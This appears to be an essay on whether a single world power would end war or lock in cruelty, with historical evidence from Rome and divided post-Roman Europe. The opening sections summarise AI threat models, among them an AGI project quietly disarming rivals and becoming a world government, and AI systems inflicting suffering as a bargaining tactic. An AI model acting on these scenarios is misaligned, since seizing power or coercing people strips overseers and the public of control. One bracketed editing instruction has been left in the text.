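# Political unification, division and cruelty: what history suggests about a world under one power

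## The question, the terms and the measures

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word this meaning, and people who think about humanity's long-term future use it to discuss what might happen if one power replaced today's nearly two hundred states. The question is whether such a power would end war and forbid cruelty or make cruelty permanent. No singleton has ever existed, so the only evidence is indirect. It comes from the long record of large empires, dominant powers and divided regions: Rome and the kingdoms that came after it, imperial China, the Holy Roman Empire, the Atlantic slave trade, Tokugawa Japan (the unified and largely closed Japan of 1603 to 1868) and the totalitarian states of the twentieth century.

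In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) gives the agency at the top of a singleton two powers. It could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it could effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition leaves the form of government open. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would all qualify. Even a moral code might qualify, if it spread everywhere and its followers enforced it on one another. A singleton also doesn't have to run its subjects' daily lives, since it could contain many groups with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does. Every empire in history falls short of this standard. Rome at its height, for example, still faced threats from Parthia on its eastern border and from would-be emperors in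 its own legions.

The subject is more pressing now because advanced AI offers a route to a singleton that no conqueror had. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) might become a world government without anyone planning it. The project's board decides whose instructions the AGI follows. If the AGI then quickly came to far exceed human ability, the project could automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. The project would then decide whether other countries ever got their power back. Forethought calls this speculative, and notes that rival countries might keep the balance by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips. But governments already face smaller versions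 of the choice between concentrating power and dividing it. As *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out, some dangers of AI are reasons to restrict the best models to a few trusted hands, while the danger of concentrated power is a reason to spread them widely.

Researchers also disagree about how a singleton would affect the risk of astronomical suffering, meaning suffering far beyond anything that has yet occurred on Earth. One worry is a cruel ruler whom nobody can remove. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits had a part in some of the worst catastrophes in history. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* adds that such people could inflict suffering indefinitely once their rule was stable. The guide also warns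 that several powerful AI systems with different goals might fail to compromise and create suffering as a tactic against each other. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks* says that competitive pressure, weak enforcement against bad actors and polarised values make such outcomes more likely, but that a singleton might make the enforcement problem irrelevant. A singleton would therefore reduce the danger from conflict but increase the danger from a cruel ruler, and nobody has good estimates of either. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that superintelligent AI could likewise cause such suffering or prevent it.

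### Two predictions

The hopeful prediction starts from coordination. Bostrom argues that a singleton could solve problems that may be insoluble for many independent states, above all arms races, which are expensive even when they never lead to war. Historians of empire describe a more modest version of this, called pacification, in which a ruler who monopolises force stops his subjects from fighting each other, if only to protect his tax revenue. If one state among many bans a profitable cruelty, the business may move to a neighbouring state, and the state that banned it may fall behind the one that still allows it. A single ruler can avoid both problems by banning the cruelty everywhere at once.

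Unification might only change what the fighting is called. A war between two kingdoms becomes a civil war between two provinces, and people still die in it. The cases can help to settle whether large states have less violence in total or only less war between states.

The gloomy prediction concerns the checks on a bad ruler that disappear along with his rivals. Bostrom notes that in a divided world, a state that stagnates or ruins its economy may fall behind its competitors. Other states may invade or intervene, some of its people may emigrate, foreign inventions may filter in, and reformers can point to a neighbour where life is better. None of this would work against a bad singleton. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, adds that a world dictator would never have to hear an opposing moral argument, and that the people most likely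 to win a contest for world rule are also more likely than average to be sadistic. Bostrom's partial answer is that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies inside itself, but this would protect people only as long as the ruler wanted it to.

Both predictions could be true. A unified world might have far fewer deaths in war but also cruelties that last far longer, and the argument would then be about how much weight each deserves. The gloomy prediction also assumes that rivals restrained cruelty, which needs checking. Leaving for another ruler's territory (exit, for short) helps only if somebody will take the refugees in, and a foreign example helps only if the foreigners behave better. *Risk factors for s-risks* describes a divided world in which every power is safe from invasion, so nobody can stop what another power does at home. MacAskill similarly argues that a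 world of many powers could also stop changing if defence stays much easier than attack.

### Three things people mean by lock-in

The fear that abuses would last is a fear of lock-in, in which values or institutions become so entrenched that they last for a very long time or permanently. The term covers at least three situations.

Sometimes "lock-in" means that values stop changing, because the people or machines in power keep the same goals forever. Sometimes it means that nobody can remove a regime, whatever its goals. Bostrom has this in mind when he suggests that surveillance and mind control might make a singleton perpetually stable, as does the economist Bryan Caplan in his work on totalitarian states that might last indefinitely. Sometimes it means only that a custom persists. In *what is lock in*, the research group Formation Research defines lock-in as any situation in which a feature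 of the world is stable for a long time, which is broad enough to include the Great Wall of China.

An institution can last while the values of the people who run it change, as the English crown has outlived almost everything its medieval holders believed. A practice can also outlast the governments that allowed it, and in many places slavery survived repeated changes of government. Persistence alone does not show that a custom was locked in, because it may last a thousand years only while nobody powerful tries to end it, and then disappear within a lifetime once somebody does.

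Reviewing MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson complained about a confusion of this kind. He took lock-in to mean that the values controlling people's actions stop changing, and objected that MacAskill conflated two very different ways this could happen. An immortal power with fixed values might take over the world and forbid all deviation, or nobody might take over and competition among many cultures might gradually select the values best at spreading. This is a distinction between causes rather than between outcomes, like the three meanings above, but it matters because a remedy for one cause could bring about the other. MacAskill wanted limits on competition, such as international rules to stop any one country from growing too populous, so that humanity would have time to reflect. Hanson replied that a body strong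 enough to enforce such limits might itself become the power that stops values from changing. He also doubted that a long life is enough to fix anyone's values, since firms, cities and nations can last more or less for ever and their values change all the time.

Hanson's point can be read as a warning about causes, but it has a more practical use for historical cases.

 

[Please delete the one-sentence paragraph just above, which is a drafting slip. The section continues here.]

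To apply this distinction to a historical cruelty that lasted for centuries, we can ask whether a ruler enforced it or competition among states rewarded it. Unification might cure a cruelty that persisted because of competition, but it would worsen one that a ruler enforced.

MacAskill has since called lock-in an awkward term. If it means a state that nobody can escape, it leaves out rulers who could change society but never choose to, and he regards those as central cases. Under the best definition he knows, from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, a feature is locked in at a given moment if its long-run fate was notably uncertain before that moment and much less uncertain afterwards. Nobody can yet tell whether any past society met this definition, because the long run has not happened yet. History, including the episode from ancient China in MacAskill's book, can show how long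 something lasted and what ended it.

### Four questions for every case

A fair comparison between, say, Rome and Tokugawa Japan needs the same four facts about each: how many people died in wars between states, how much violence there was within states, which institutional cruelties existed, and how long those cruelties lasted. Violence within states ranges from murder and banditry to rebellion and civil war. Institutional cruelty means severe suffering inflicted as a matter of law, custom or policy, such as slavery, judicial torture or religious persecution.

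The first two questions belong together because unification moves deaths from one count to the other. The third needs a separate measure because a peaceful country can still be cruel. A slave who lives out his life on an estate, for example, adds nothing to the count of violent deaths. The *Beginner's guide* treats slavery as suffering that slaveholders mostly permitted in order to get something else they wanted, and warns that future minds could meet the same indifference. The fourth question bears most directly on lock-in.

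### Counting the dead

A death rate adjusts the total number of deaths for population and time. Suppose a war kills one million people in a population of 100 million over ten years. That is 0.1 percent of the population a year, usually written as 100 per 100,000 a year. The same number of deaths over ten years in a kingdom of 10 million would be 1,000 per 100,000 a year. Populous empires have enormous death totals partly because of their size, so ranking wars by number of dead tends to make these empires look worse than ranking by rate would.

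A rate also depends on the period chosen. If ninety years of peace follow those ten years of war, the rate for the whole century drops to about 10 per 100,000 a year. People can quote whichever period suits their view of empires, so it is safer to give the rates for both the decade and the century. A rate describes the danger an average person lived with, but totals still matter to anyone worried about astronomical suffering, who cares how much suffering there is altogether.

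Every rate also needs a population figure, and old figures are unreliable. Many come from tax registers. When a register shrinks after a civil war, some of the missing people have died, some have fled, and some still live in villages that tax collectors no longer reach. Counting them all as dead can exaggerate the death toll several times over.

For most of the past nobody counted killings, so archaeologists use bones to estimate violence. The skeletal trauma rate is the share of excavated skeletons with injuries that point to violence. Its main advantage is that it does not depend on written records. But many fatal wounds never touch bone, a broken forearm may come from a blow or a fall, and soldiers who died far from home are missing from the village cemetery. Older people have also had more time to accumulate healed injuries, so two cemeteries can have different rates simply because the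 people in them died at different ages.

A trauma rate, the share of skeletons with injuries, also measures something different from an annual death rate. In a population of constant size with a life expectancy at birth of 30 years, about 3,300 of every 100,000 people die each year, so 100 violent deaths per 100,000 would make up about 3 percent of all deaths. The trauma rate could be lower than 3 percent because some wounds left no mark on bone, or higher because some people survived a beating and died of fever decades later. Trauma rates work best for comparing similar cemeteries from the same region before and after a change of rule.

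Where the archives survive, court records allow something closer to a modern murder rate. But a government that extends its reach will record more killings even if the number of killings stays the same, which makes strong states look more violent on paper than weak ones. Courts also ignored violence that the law allowed, such as a master beating a slave to death where that was legal.

Most of the numbers for ancient and medieval wars come from chroniclers, who are the least reliable source. Victors and victims both exaggerated how many people the victors had killed, and a round figure often meant little more than "a great many", so chronicles are better evidence that a massacre happened than of its size. Modern writers sometimes repeat these figures without mentioning the uncertainty. MacAskill, for example, repeats an estimate that about 200,000 Cathars were killed in the Albigensian Crusade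 of 1209 to 1229, though nobody had counted the Cathars beforehand.

### Making an empire and living in one

Many arguments about empires go wrong because they don't separate the violence that creates an empire from the violence under its rule. An appalling conquest can be followed by a real peace, though the people killed in the conquest don't benefit from it. As an invented example, suppose a conqueror kills one million people while taking over a region of 20 million, and his rule then cuts the violent death rate from 100 to 50 per 100,000 a year. That saves 10,000 lives a year, so it would take a century for the lives saved to equal the lives lost. If the empire falls apart after sixty years, the conquest will have killed more people than the peace saved, even without counting deaths in the wars of its collapse.

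The wars that follow an empire's collapse are harder to assign to unity or division, because the empire's fall sets them off but rival successors fight them. Counting conquest, settled rule and collapse separately is the cleanest approach.

The balance between these might look quite different for a singleton. Bostrom warns that creating one by force, against opponents with real power of their own, could be very destructive, though he also imagines routes without conquest, such as a gradual convergence of values. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that a world government without competitors, helped by AI, could last for an extremely long time. Over a long enough period, even a terrible founding war becomes a small part of the total, and collapse adds nothing if it never comes. The total then depends mainly on how the singleton treats the people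 under it, year after year.

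## The Roman Empire: conquest, internal peace and its subjects' health

Rome comes first because it is the only state to have kept lasting control of the whole Mediterranean coast. It conquered that coast through centuries of nearly continuous war and then held it for about four hundred years, long enough to compare the violence of conquest with that of settled rule. Roman writers described their own institutional cruelties in detail, usually without embarrassment, and archaeologists have excavated enough skeletons to study whether ordinary people's health got better or worse.

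### How conquest paid for itself

Rome was at war in 291 of the 310 years from 410 to 101 BCE, according to the historian Walter Scheidel, whose book *Escape from Rome* argues that Europe gained from the empire's fall. His count treats a war against Hannibal the same as one against a hill tribe, so it measures how often Rome fought, not how many people died. *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions* (Koyama 2021), a review of the book, adds estimates that in 225 BCE the republic had about 160,000 soldiers in a population of 3 million. That is 5.3 percent of the population, or roughly one adult man in every five or six. Settled farming societies normally kept less than 1 percent of their people under arms, because soldiers had to be fed but grew no food. Eighteenth-century Prussia and Sweden reached levels comparable to Rome's, but Sweden's military power soon collapsed, while Rome kept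 up its effort for centuries.

Rome could do this because it asked the Italians it defeated for soldiers instead of taxes. The defeated communities became allies, and their leading families benefited enough to stay in the alliance. Each victory therefore enlarged the army available for the next war. The arrangement also depended on further wars, since allies who supplied soldiers in peacetime got little in return. Koyama compares the republic to a criminal gang that "compensated its victims by enrolling them in further criminal activities". Rome was also unusually generous with citizenship, which it gave to immigrants and freed slaves. Its rivals had nothing similar. Rome could lose an army and raise another, but the Greek-ruled kingdoms of Egypt and Syria each relied on a core of about 36,000 trained troops whom they could not easily replace.

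People from outside Italy more often entered the Roman system as slaves. The Roman historian Livy wrote that in 167 BCE an army sacked seventy towns in Epirus, in north-western Greece, and enslaved 150,000 people. Plutarch wrote that Julius Caesar killed a million Gauls in the 50s BCE and captured another million. Such round numbers are suspect, but Caesar himself wrote that buyers counted 53,000 captives from a single town.

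The growth of Roman slavery had causes besides war. Jongman, Jacobs and Klein Goldewijk (2019), in *Health and wealth in the Roman Empire*, cite about 800 records of slaves buying their freedom at Delphi in Greece. The price of freedom doubled between the early second century BCE and the late first, from roughly 3,500 to 7,000 kilograms of wheat. More captives alone should have lowered the price, so they conclude that demand grew even faster than supply. Slavery also predated Roman rule in some provinces. Redfern (2020), in *Iron Age 'Predatory Landscapes'*, for example, looks for captives and slaves in British burials from before the conquest.

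### How peaceful was the Roman peace?

By about 100 CE the army had grown to 360,000 men, but soldiers made up only 0.6 percent of the empire's population of some 60 million, about a ninth of the share in 225 BCE. Most of the legions were on the frontiers. The Jewish historian Josephus has a king tell a rebellious crowd that 1,200 soldiers were enough to hold Gaul. The king is arguing for submission, but the claim had to be believable to readers who knew the empire. ACOUP's *Collections* (2022), a series of essays by the ancient historian Bret Devereaux, describes how Rome suppressed piracy and greatly reduced large-scale warfare at sea.

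An army's size measures the burden of war rather than the deaths, and a frightened province may need as few soldiers as a contented one. Skeletons offer a partial check. At Maiden Castle, a hillfort in Dorset, excavators in the 1930s found dozens of people with lethal weapon injuries and blamed a Roman massacre. Smith, Russell and Cheetham (2025), in *Fraught with High Tragedy*, used radiocarbon dating to show that the deaths came in clusters, probably over several generations, and mostly in the early and middle decades of the first century CE. Russell now describes the killings as Britons killing Britons. The three also write, in a passage that Countryfile quotes, that such violence ended "within a generation or so" of the founding of the Roman province. The decline looks like pacification, but the decades before the conquest seem to have been unusually violent there, so some of it might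 have happened anyway.

People used the cemetery of Wederath-Belginum in western Germany before and after the conquest, which allows a broader comparison. Wolf-Rüdiger Teegen examined the cremated remains of 364 people from the late Iron Age, 113 from the early Roman period and 1,212 from later Roman times. According to Archaeology Magazine's *Cemetery Study Detects Roman Lifestyle Changes* (2024), people in the Roman period were less likely to have experienced violence and more likely to reach their sixties. Cremation destroys many signs of injury, but it did so in all three groups, so the direction of change is more trustworthy than the rates.

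Some regions had little violence before Roman rule. *The Late Iron Age in Switzerland*, a review of pre-Roman burials, lists head injuries in only 9 of 231 people from ordinary graves. Almost all the injuries had healed, and they may have come from fights or accidents. No murder rate exists for any Roman province, so nobody knows how much everyday violence fell.

Large revolts also broke the peace, in the Balkans in 6 CE, in Britain under Boudica in about 60, and in Judaea in 66 and again in 132. The historian Cassius Dio wrote that the Romans killed 580,000 men in the fighting during the last of these revolts, and that famine and disease killed more than anyone could count. If his figure for the fighting is right, it comes to about 280 deaths per 100,000 people a year across the whole empire for three and a half years, or about 10 per 100,000 a year when averaged over the whole century.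 The rate for Judaea alone would be high over any period.

Unification also replaced wars between states with wars between generals. Rival commanders fought for the throne in 69 CE and again in the 190s. Between 235 and 284, more than twenty emperors held power, and most lost it violently. For over a decade, breakaway rulers held Gaul in the west and much of the east, and invaders crossed frontiers whose garrisons had left to fight other Romans. No credible death toll exists for this third-century crisis. Devereaux argues that the civil wars of the fourth century, at least, stayed within limited areas and did less damage than the constant warfare before and after Roman rule. This is plausible, since a would-be emperor had reason to spare the people he hoped to tax, but it is a historian's judgement rather than a measurement of the damage.

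Gaul allows a rough estimate of whether the peace saved as many lives as the conquest took. Suppose that Caesar's war did kill a million people, and that Gaul then had an average of seven million inhabitants over five hundred years of Roman rule. (One modern estimate, which ACOUP reproduces, is nine million for Gaul and Roman Germany together in 164 CE.) Roman rule would have had to prevent about 29 violent deaths per 100,000 people a year to make up for those killed. That is a modest reduction for a region of warring tribes, and the required figure would be lower if Plutarch exaggerated the death toll. But even if the peace prevented 100 deaths per 100,000 a year, it would have taken about 140 years to save a million lives. The estimate also leaves out the million people whom Caesar supposedly captured.

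### Slavery, torture, crucifixion and the arena

Surviving census returns from Roman Egypt list about one person in ten as a slave, and the share in Italy was probably higher. Owners could beat their slaves, use them for sex and sell their children. Slaves who worked in the mines often died young.

Roman courts normally accepted a slave's evidence only under torture, because they assumed a slave would otherwise say whatever the master wanted. Courts generally could not torture slaves for evidence against their own master, except in cases such as treason. If a slave murdered the master at home, the law called for the torture and execution of every slave in the house. In 61 CE the Senate applied this rule to the household of a murdered official, Pedanius Secundus. The historian Tacitus reports that about 400 slaves died, and that the emperor Nero lined the route with soldiers because a crowd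 had tried to stop the executions. At least some Romans therefore objected to the law, but they had no power to change it.

The Romans mainly crucified slaves, rebels and free people of low status. After Spartacus's slave revolt in 71 BCE, the general Crassus crucified 6,000 captured rebels along the road from Capua to Rome. In *The rewards of ruin*, Kemp repeats Scheidel's observation that public crucifixions and armed men rounding up women to sell were normal sights at Rome's peak.

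Romans staged killing as entertainment. A programme in the arena might include fights between gladiators, most of them slaves, captives or condemned men, as well as animal hunts and the execution of criminals by wild beasts. Conquest spread the practice, and more than two hundred amphitheatres are known from across the empire. Unification could end one cruelty in a province and bring in another. In Gaul, Roman emperors suppressed the human sacrifices that they attributed to the Druids, while rich Gauls built amphitheatres to show how Roman they had become.

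### Which cruelties ended, and why

Some pagan emperors used their power to restrain slaveholders. In the second century, Hadrian barred owners from executing slaves without a magistrate's judgment, and his successor Antoninus Pius made owners liable to punishment for killing a slave without cause. In principle these rules bound slaveholders from Britain to Syria. Officials may not have enforced them often, since a slave had few ways to complain.

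Uniform law did not always bring more protection. In 212 the emperor Caracalla gave citizenship to nearly all free inhabitants of the empire, but by then judges increasingly distinguished between respectable and humble people. A poor citizen could be flogged and tortured in ways that earlier citizens had escaped, as torture spread from slaves to the free poor.

Constantine, the first Christian emperor, probably abolished crucifixion in the early fourth century, out of respect for the cross. Executioners turned to other methods. In 325 he also condemned gladiatorial combat and told judges to send convicts to the mines instead, but the fights continued for most of a century. They died out in the west in the early fifth century, after the emperor Honorius acted against them. Christian disapproval contributed, as did a lack of money, because games were expensive and the cities and rich families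 that paid for them declined as the western empire fell. The hunts lasted longer, and men still fought wild animals at Rome in 523, under a Gothic king, almost fifty years after the last western emperor lost his throne.

Neither Christianity nor the fall of Rome ended slavery. Churches and bishops owned slaves, and Constantine's main concession was to let owners free slaves in church. Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in what is now Turkey, condemned owning people in a sermon of about 380, but almost no one followed him. The kingdoms that replaced the western empire kept slavery in their laws. The emperor Justinian's lawyers also included the rules for torture in their legal compilation of the sixth century, and European courts took them up again about seven hundred years later.

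Unification made religious persecution more thorough. Around 250, the emperor Decius ordered nearly everyone in the empire to sacrifice to the gods, and Christians who refused risked prison or death. By the end of the fourth century, Christian emperors had banned the same sacrifices and were punishing heretics, again in every province.

In lock-in terms, Roman slavery was a practice that persisted through several changes of regime and even a change of religion. The emperors enforced it, for example by helping owners recover runaways, but it did not depend on one ruler's fixed values. Hardly anyone with power wanted to end it, and buyers wanted more slaves. Stronger rivals would probably not have helped end it either, since Persia and the Germanic peoples beyond the Rhine also kept slaves. A runaway might find a different master across the frontier, but reformers had no neighbouring state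 without slaves to cite as an example.

### Health in town and country

The best regional evidence on how Roman rule affected health comes from England. In *Assessing the impact of Roman occupation on England*, Pitt (2025) examined 646 skeletons from 24 sites in the south and centre, dating from the fourth century BCE to the fourth century CE. She chose 372 children who died before the age of three and a half and 274 women aged 18 to 45, because a mother's health affects her baby's and hardship in the first thousand days after conception can damage health for life. She counted lesions, the marks that infection, poor diet or other stress leaves on bones and teeth, in three groups.

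| Share of skeletons affected | Iron Age | Roman countryside | Roman towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children with any lesion | 26.0% | 41.0% | 61.5% |
| Children with defects in tooth enamel | 4.5% | 18.1% | 34.5% |
| Women with any lesion | 62.1% | 63.5% | 81.1% |
| Women with signs of vitamin deficiency | 1.1% | 4.3% | 28.8% |

The harm was clearest in towns, where Pitt suspects it came from crowding, pollution, a narrower diet and lead from pipes and tableware. The rural evidence is mixed. Antiquity's press release, *New study confirms that Roman urbanism was bad for health* (2025), reports no statistical difference between the Iron Age and rural Roman skeletons. That is true of the women, but the rate of bone infections among the children rose significantly, from 15.3 to 28.5 percent.

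Pitt found severely stunted growth in 3 percent of Iron Age children, 25 percent of rural Roman ones and 52 percent of urban ones, but much of this gap may come from the ages at which the children died. No child younger than about six months had severely stunted growth, and 48 of the 65 Iron Age children in this comparison had died around birth, against only 7 of the 27 from towns. The same problem could affect the other comparisons between children, since older children have had more time to develop lesions. The women's results mostly avoid it, and they suggest that the harm was tied to towns rather than to Roman rule everywhere. Iron Age Britons also buried few of their dead intact, so the Iron Age sample may not be typical.

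### Why were people shorter under Rome?

Height is a common measure of health because illness and hunger in childhood stunt growth. Koepke and Baten, using data from 314 European sites, found that average height did not increase under the empire but did in the fifth and sixth centuries. Jongman and colleagues then built a larger dataset for the Roman world, with over 10,000 adults born between 500 BCE and 750 CE. Because many skeletons are incomplete, they combined measurements of the thigh, shin, upper arm and forearm into a single score for each fifty-year period. The score fell during the last two centuries BCE and reached its lowest point in the late first century CE, when the empire was near the peak of its power. It recovered slowly from the second century and rose quickly from the fifth.

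The score has no units, so it cannot be converted into centimetres. Kemp says Romans in Italy were 8 cm shorter than they might have been, but this is the gap between real people and a projection of earlier growth, not a measured fall. The results have also depended heavily on sample size. An earlier and much smaller set of Roman bones suggested the opposite trend, with people growing taller under the early empire and shorter after the empire fell. Devereaux used those bones to argue that the fall was a disaster for ordinary people, and later added a note on the new results.

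The cause of the decline in height matters more here than its size. Kemp mainly blames the state, which took grain in tax and left peasants with a poorer diet, though he also mentions disease in cities. If he is right, short skeletons are evidence of exploitation. Jongman and colleagues think infection is the likelier cause, because people were apparently eating better while getting shorter. Finds of animal bones suggest that people ate more meat, and the animals themselves were bigger. In Egypt, family incomes rose from about twice subsistence to four times that level before a great epidemic in 165. But constant infection may keep a child short even on a good diet, and Romans lived close together in large towns, with ships and roads that spread disease along with goods.

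Devereaux reports this explanation in ACOUP but objects to the data because wealthier Romans tended to cremate their dead, which would leave mostly poorer, shorter people in the sample. Jongman and colleagues doubt that this could explain the whole trend, since class would then have to matter more than the period in which people lived. Devereaux replies that class may well have mattered more. *The Key Question in the Fall of the Roman Empire*, a post on the blog Book and Sword, disagrees with Devereaux. Its author had never before met an ancient historian who saw the bones and denied that something went terribly wrong with health.

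The timing helps separate these explanations. Cremation could have distorted the low scores of the first century, but burial had become usual in most of the west well before the sharp rise of the fifth, so it cannot easily explain that rise. Extraction by the state fits the fifth century, when tax collection broke down, but not the slow improvement before it, when taxes were getting heavier. Population density fits both periods, because numbers fell after the epidemic of 165 and again as the western empire collapsed. Pitt's results also point to density rather than extraction, because rural women were about as healthy as their Iron Age predecessors even though country people paid taxes and rents too. Roberts, Larsen and Baten (2019), in *The Backbone of Europe*, likewise connect good health in the early Middle Ages partly with a smaller population after the plague of the sixth century.

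So density and disease are probably the main cause, with extraction playing some part, because taxes and rents fed the towns where people fell ill. Migration may also have contributed to the later rise in height in places such as Britain. The empire bears some responsibility for the disease because it built the roads and made the seas safe for trade. But this was a side effect of prosperity that nobody at the time understood, and height is a poor measure of how cruelly a government treats its subjects.

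Claims that people lived longer after Rome also need care. *Demography and life histories across the Roman frontier in Germany 400–700 ce* (Blöcher, Vallini and colleagues, 2026) estimates a life expectancy of 43.3 years for men and 39.8 for women. Live Science compares this with earlier estimates of 20 to 25 years for the Roman Empire, but the two sets of figures come from different populations and methods. At Wederath-Belginum, people lived longer under Rome than before it.

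### Answers to the four questions

Rome's history supports the hopeful prediction about wars between states, but only after a long delay. It took three centuries of conquest to give the people of the interior provinces perhaps two centuries with very little interstate war.

Violence within the empire probably fell too, at least in places like Dorset where it had been high. But the evidence is thin, and the third-century crisis was bad enough that an average over the empire's whole life would look much worse than one for the years around 100 CE.

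Rome's institutional cruelties were severe, and central power could reduce cruelty or add to it. It allowed both Hadrian to restrain slaveholders and Decius to persecute Christians across the whole empire.

Gladiators fought at Rome for nearly seven hundred years, from 264 BCE to the early fifth century, and crucifixion lasted for at least five hundred. Both ended under Roman emperors. Slavery outlasted the western empire. An emperor who wanted to abolish it would have had no foreign competitor to fear, but no emperor wanted to.

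## Europe after Rome: Scheidel's case for division

After the western empire fell, no ruler could have abolished slavery or torture throughout Europe, because nobody ruled enough of it. Some Enlightenment writers thought Europeans had gained from this division. In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), the French judge Montesquieu argued that Asia's great plains favoured despotic empires, while natural barriers split Europe into medium-sized states whose rulers could govern by law. He thought a European state that abandoned law would decline and fall behind its neighbours. The Scottish philosopher David Hume had argued in 1742 that learning does best among independent states that trade with each other. He reasoned that the ruler of a small state finds it harder to overawe his subjects, and that foreigners will criticise a theory that everyone at home admires.

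In *Escape from Rome* (2019), Scheidel turned these suggestions into a full historical argument. In his view, modern economic growth began in north-western Europe because nobody ever rebuilt the Roman Empire. He was writing about prosperity, so whether division also made Europeans less cruel needs a separate test.

### From weak kings to competing states

At its height, Rome ruled over 80 percent of Europe's people. No later power ruled more than about 20 percent. In China, India and the Middle East, by contrast, new large empires kept forming after earlier ones collapsed. Scheidel thinks the fall of Rome needs little explanation, since empires generally fall. He thinks the puzzle is why nothing similar replaced it.

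Scheidel places the decisive change between about 500 and 1000. Roman emperors had taxed land and used the money to pay soldiers, so they controlled both the revenue and the army. Under the Germanic kings who followed, the tax system decayed and warriors came to live off their own estates, which meant they could ignore a distant king. By the High Middle Ages, kings had the titles, lords and knights had most of the armed force, the Catholic Church had religious authority, and lords and merchants competed for wealth. Anyone who wanted to build an empire would have had to create a tax system from nothing and subdue all these groups.

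Weak kings who needed money for a war had to ask nobles, clergy and townsmen, who wanted something in return. Parliaments grew out of these negotiations. The bargains also made kings safer, since a nobleman who could negotiate had less reason to rebel. Koyama cites research by Lisa Blaydes and Eric Chaney, who used the length of rulers' reigns to show that Europe began to diverge from the Middle East in the ninth century.

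From about 1500, governments regained control of armies and taxes and fought each other on a larger scale. Scheidel explains why this competition rewarded experiment, in extracts reprinted in Heller's *Systemic Inter-State Fragmentation Enabled the European Miracle*. A government that found a better way to borrow money or build ships gained on its rivals, which had to copy it or fall behind. Because the main states survived for centuries, improvements could accumulate. An emperor who already held nearly everything worth having in his region had less to gain from experiments and worried more about holding his provinces together.

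Ocean exploration is one of Scheidel's examples. Between 1405 and 1433, the Ming emperors of China sent huge fleets as far as East Africa, at great expense and for little material return. Then opinion at court changed and the voyages stopped. Scheidel, whom Koyama quotes, calls the voyages "a textbook case of monopolistic decision making". Columbus failed to persuade the king of Portugal in the 1480s, but he sent his brother to try the English and French courts, and Spain eventually paid for his voyage. Because Europe was divided, no single ruler's refusal could have ended European exploration or prevented the overseas conquests that followed.

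### Rewriting history as little as possible

The claim that Europe needed division depends on what a reunited Europe would have been like, and no such Europe ever existed. Scheidel therefore uses counterfactuals, with two rules to limit speculation. He changes as little of the real past as he can, and he doesn't base an important conclusion on a long chain of further effects from the change.

He then considers whether a small change could have produced a second Rome in any of seven cases: the eastern emperor Justinian's reconquests in the sixth century, the Arab conquests, Charlemagne's Frankish empire, the medieval German emperors, the Mongol invasion, the Habsburgs and Ottomans in the sixteenth century, and France from Louis XIV to Napoleon. Justinian may have had the best chance. His armies retook Italy and North Africa, but plague and new invasions reversed many of these gains, and he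 never had the manpower of the Roman Republic. The Mongols could beat European armies, but they needed about ten horses for every man, far more than western Europe could feed. In every case a lasting empire would have required several large changes at once, so Scheidel concludes that reunification was always unlikely.

The rules help, but a historian still has to judge which changes count as small. Turchin (2020), in *The Great Escape*, accepts most of Scheidel's argument but thinks counterfactuals need explicit mathematical models, because otherwise nobody can check how the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Koyama is more lenient. He grants that the method is "more of an art than a science", but points out that anyone who says what caused a historical event is already using a counterfactual.

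### Why nobody reunited Europe

In *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (2023), Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues built a model of the kind Turchin wanted. They divided the world's land into 65,641 hexagons, each with a radius of about a day's walk, and recorded how rugged, hot, cold and fertile each one was. Every hexagon starts as an independent state in 1000 BCE, and the simulation runs in five-year steps until 1500 CE. Fertile hexagons get into more wars, and the winner takes the disputed hexagon. Hexagons on a border can also break away.

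If two states have total farm output A and B, and d measures how hard the disputed ground is to conquer, the chance that the first state wins is A/(A + B) × 1/(1 + d). On flat ground in a mild climate, d is zero, so two states with equal output each win half the time. On very rugged ground, d is about 2, so each wins one war in six and the remaining two-thirds of wars end without conquest. A state that gets an early lead on flat, fertile land therefore tends to keep growing, while mountains protect its weaker neighbours.

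They measured unity by squaring each state's share of the territory and adding up the results, which gives 1 for a single state and 0.2 for five equal ones. Across 30 runs, the average for China passed 0.5 by about 500 CE and approached 1 by 1500, when Europe's was still about 0.2. They then changed the map to find out why. Without mountains, seas or harsh climates, Europe unified, but still a few centuries later than China, because China's best farmland lies closer together. With the obstacles restored and all land equally fertile, Europe stayed divided. The two regions unified at a similar pace only when they removed the obstacles and also made all land equally fertile.

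Turchin doubts that mountains and coastlines explain much. A plain runs across northern Europe from south-western France to Russia, and armies have repeatedly crossed it to take Paris or Moscow without creating a lasting empire. He puts more weight on distance from the Eurasian steppe, the grassland whose mounted archers threatened farming peoples and pushed them to combine into large states. He also found that an early version of the simulation differed seriously from history, with only one of its 49 unifications of China beginning near Xi'an, the most common actual starting point.

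Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues partly answer Scheidel in the published version. When they added the steppe and the fertile soils of the north-west, the plain around Xi'an became one of the places where unification began. But Europe stayed divided in the model with or without the steppe, so his explanation isn't needed to produce that result. The model also leaves out alliances, which helped to stop Louis XIV and Napoleon.

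### How an unpopular idea survived

Division between states could also protect individuals. In a passage quoted in *Mokyr on Enlightenment* (Bray, 2017), the economic historian Joel Mokyr describes how people who benefit from accepted beliefs use charges such as heresy and blasphemy to keep new ideas out. They have to win over only one government in a single empire, but in Europe they needed many governments to act together, and these were often enemies and, after the Reformation, often of different churches. In *Creativity, Diversity, and Technological Development*, Mokyr argues that this made suppression almost impossible, because original thinkers could move and no single ruler controlled them. He measured how much a sample of creative people moved and found differences between countries and periods.

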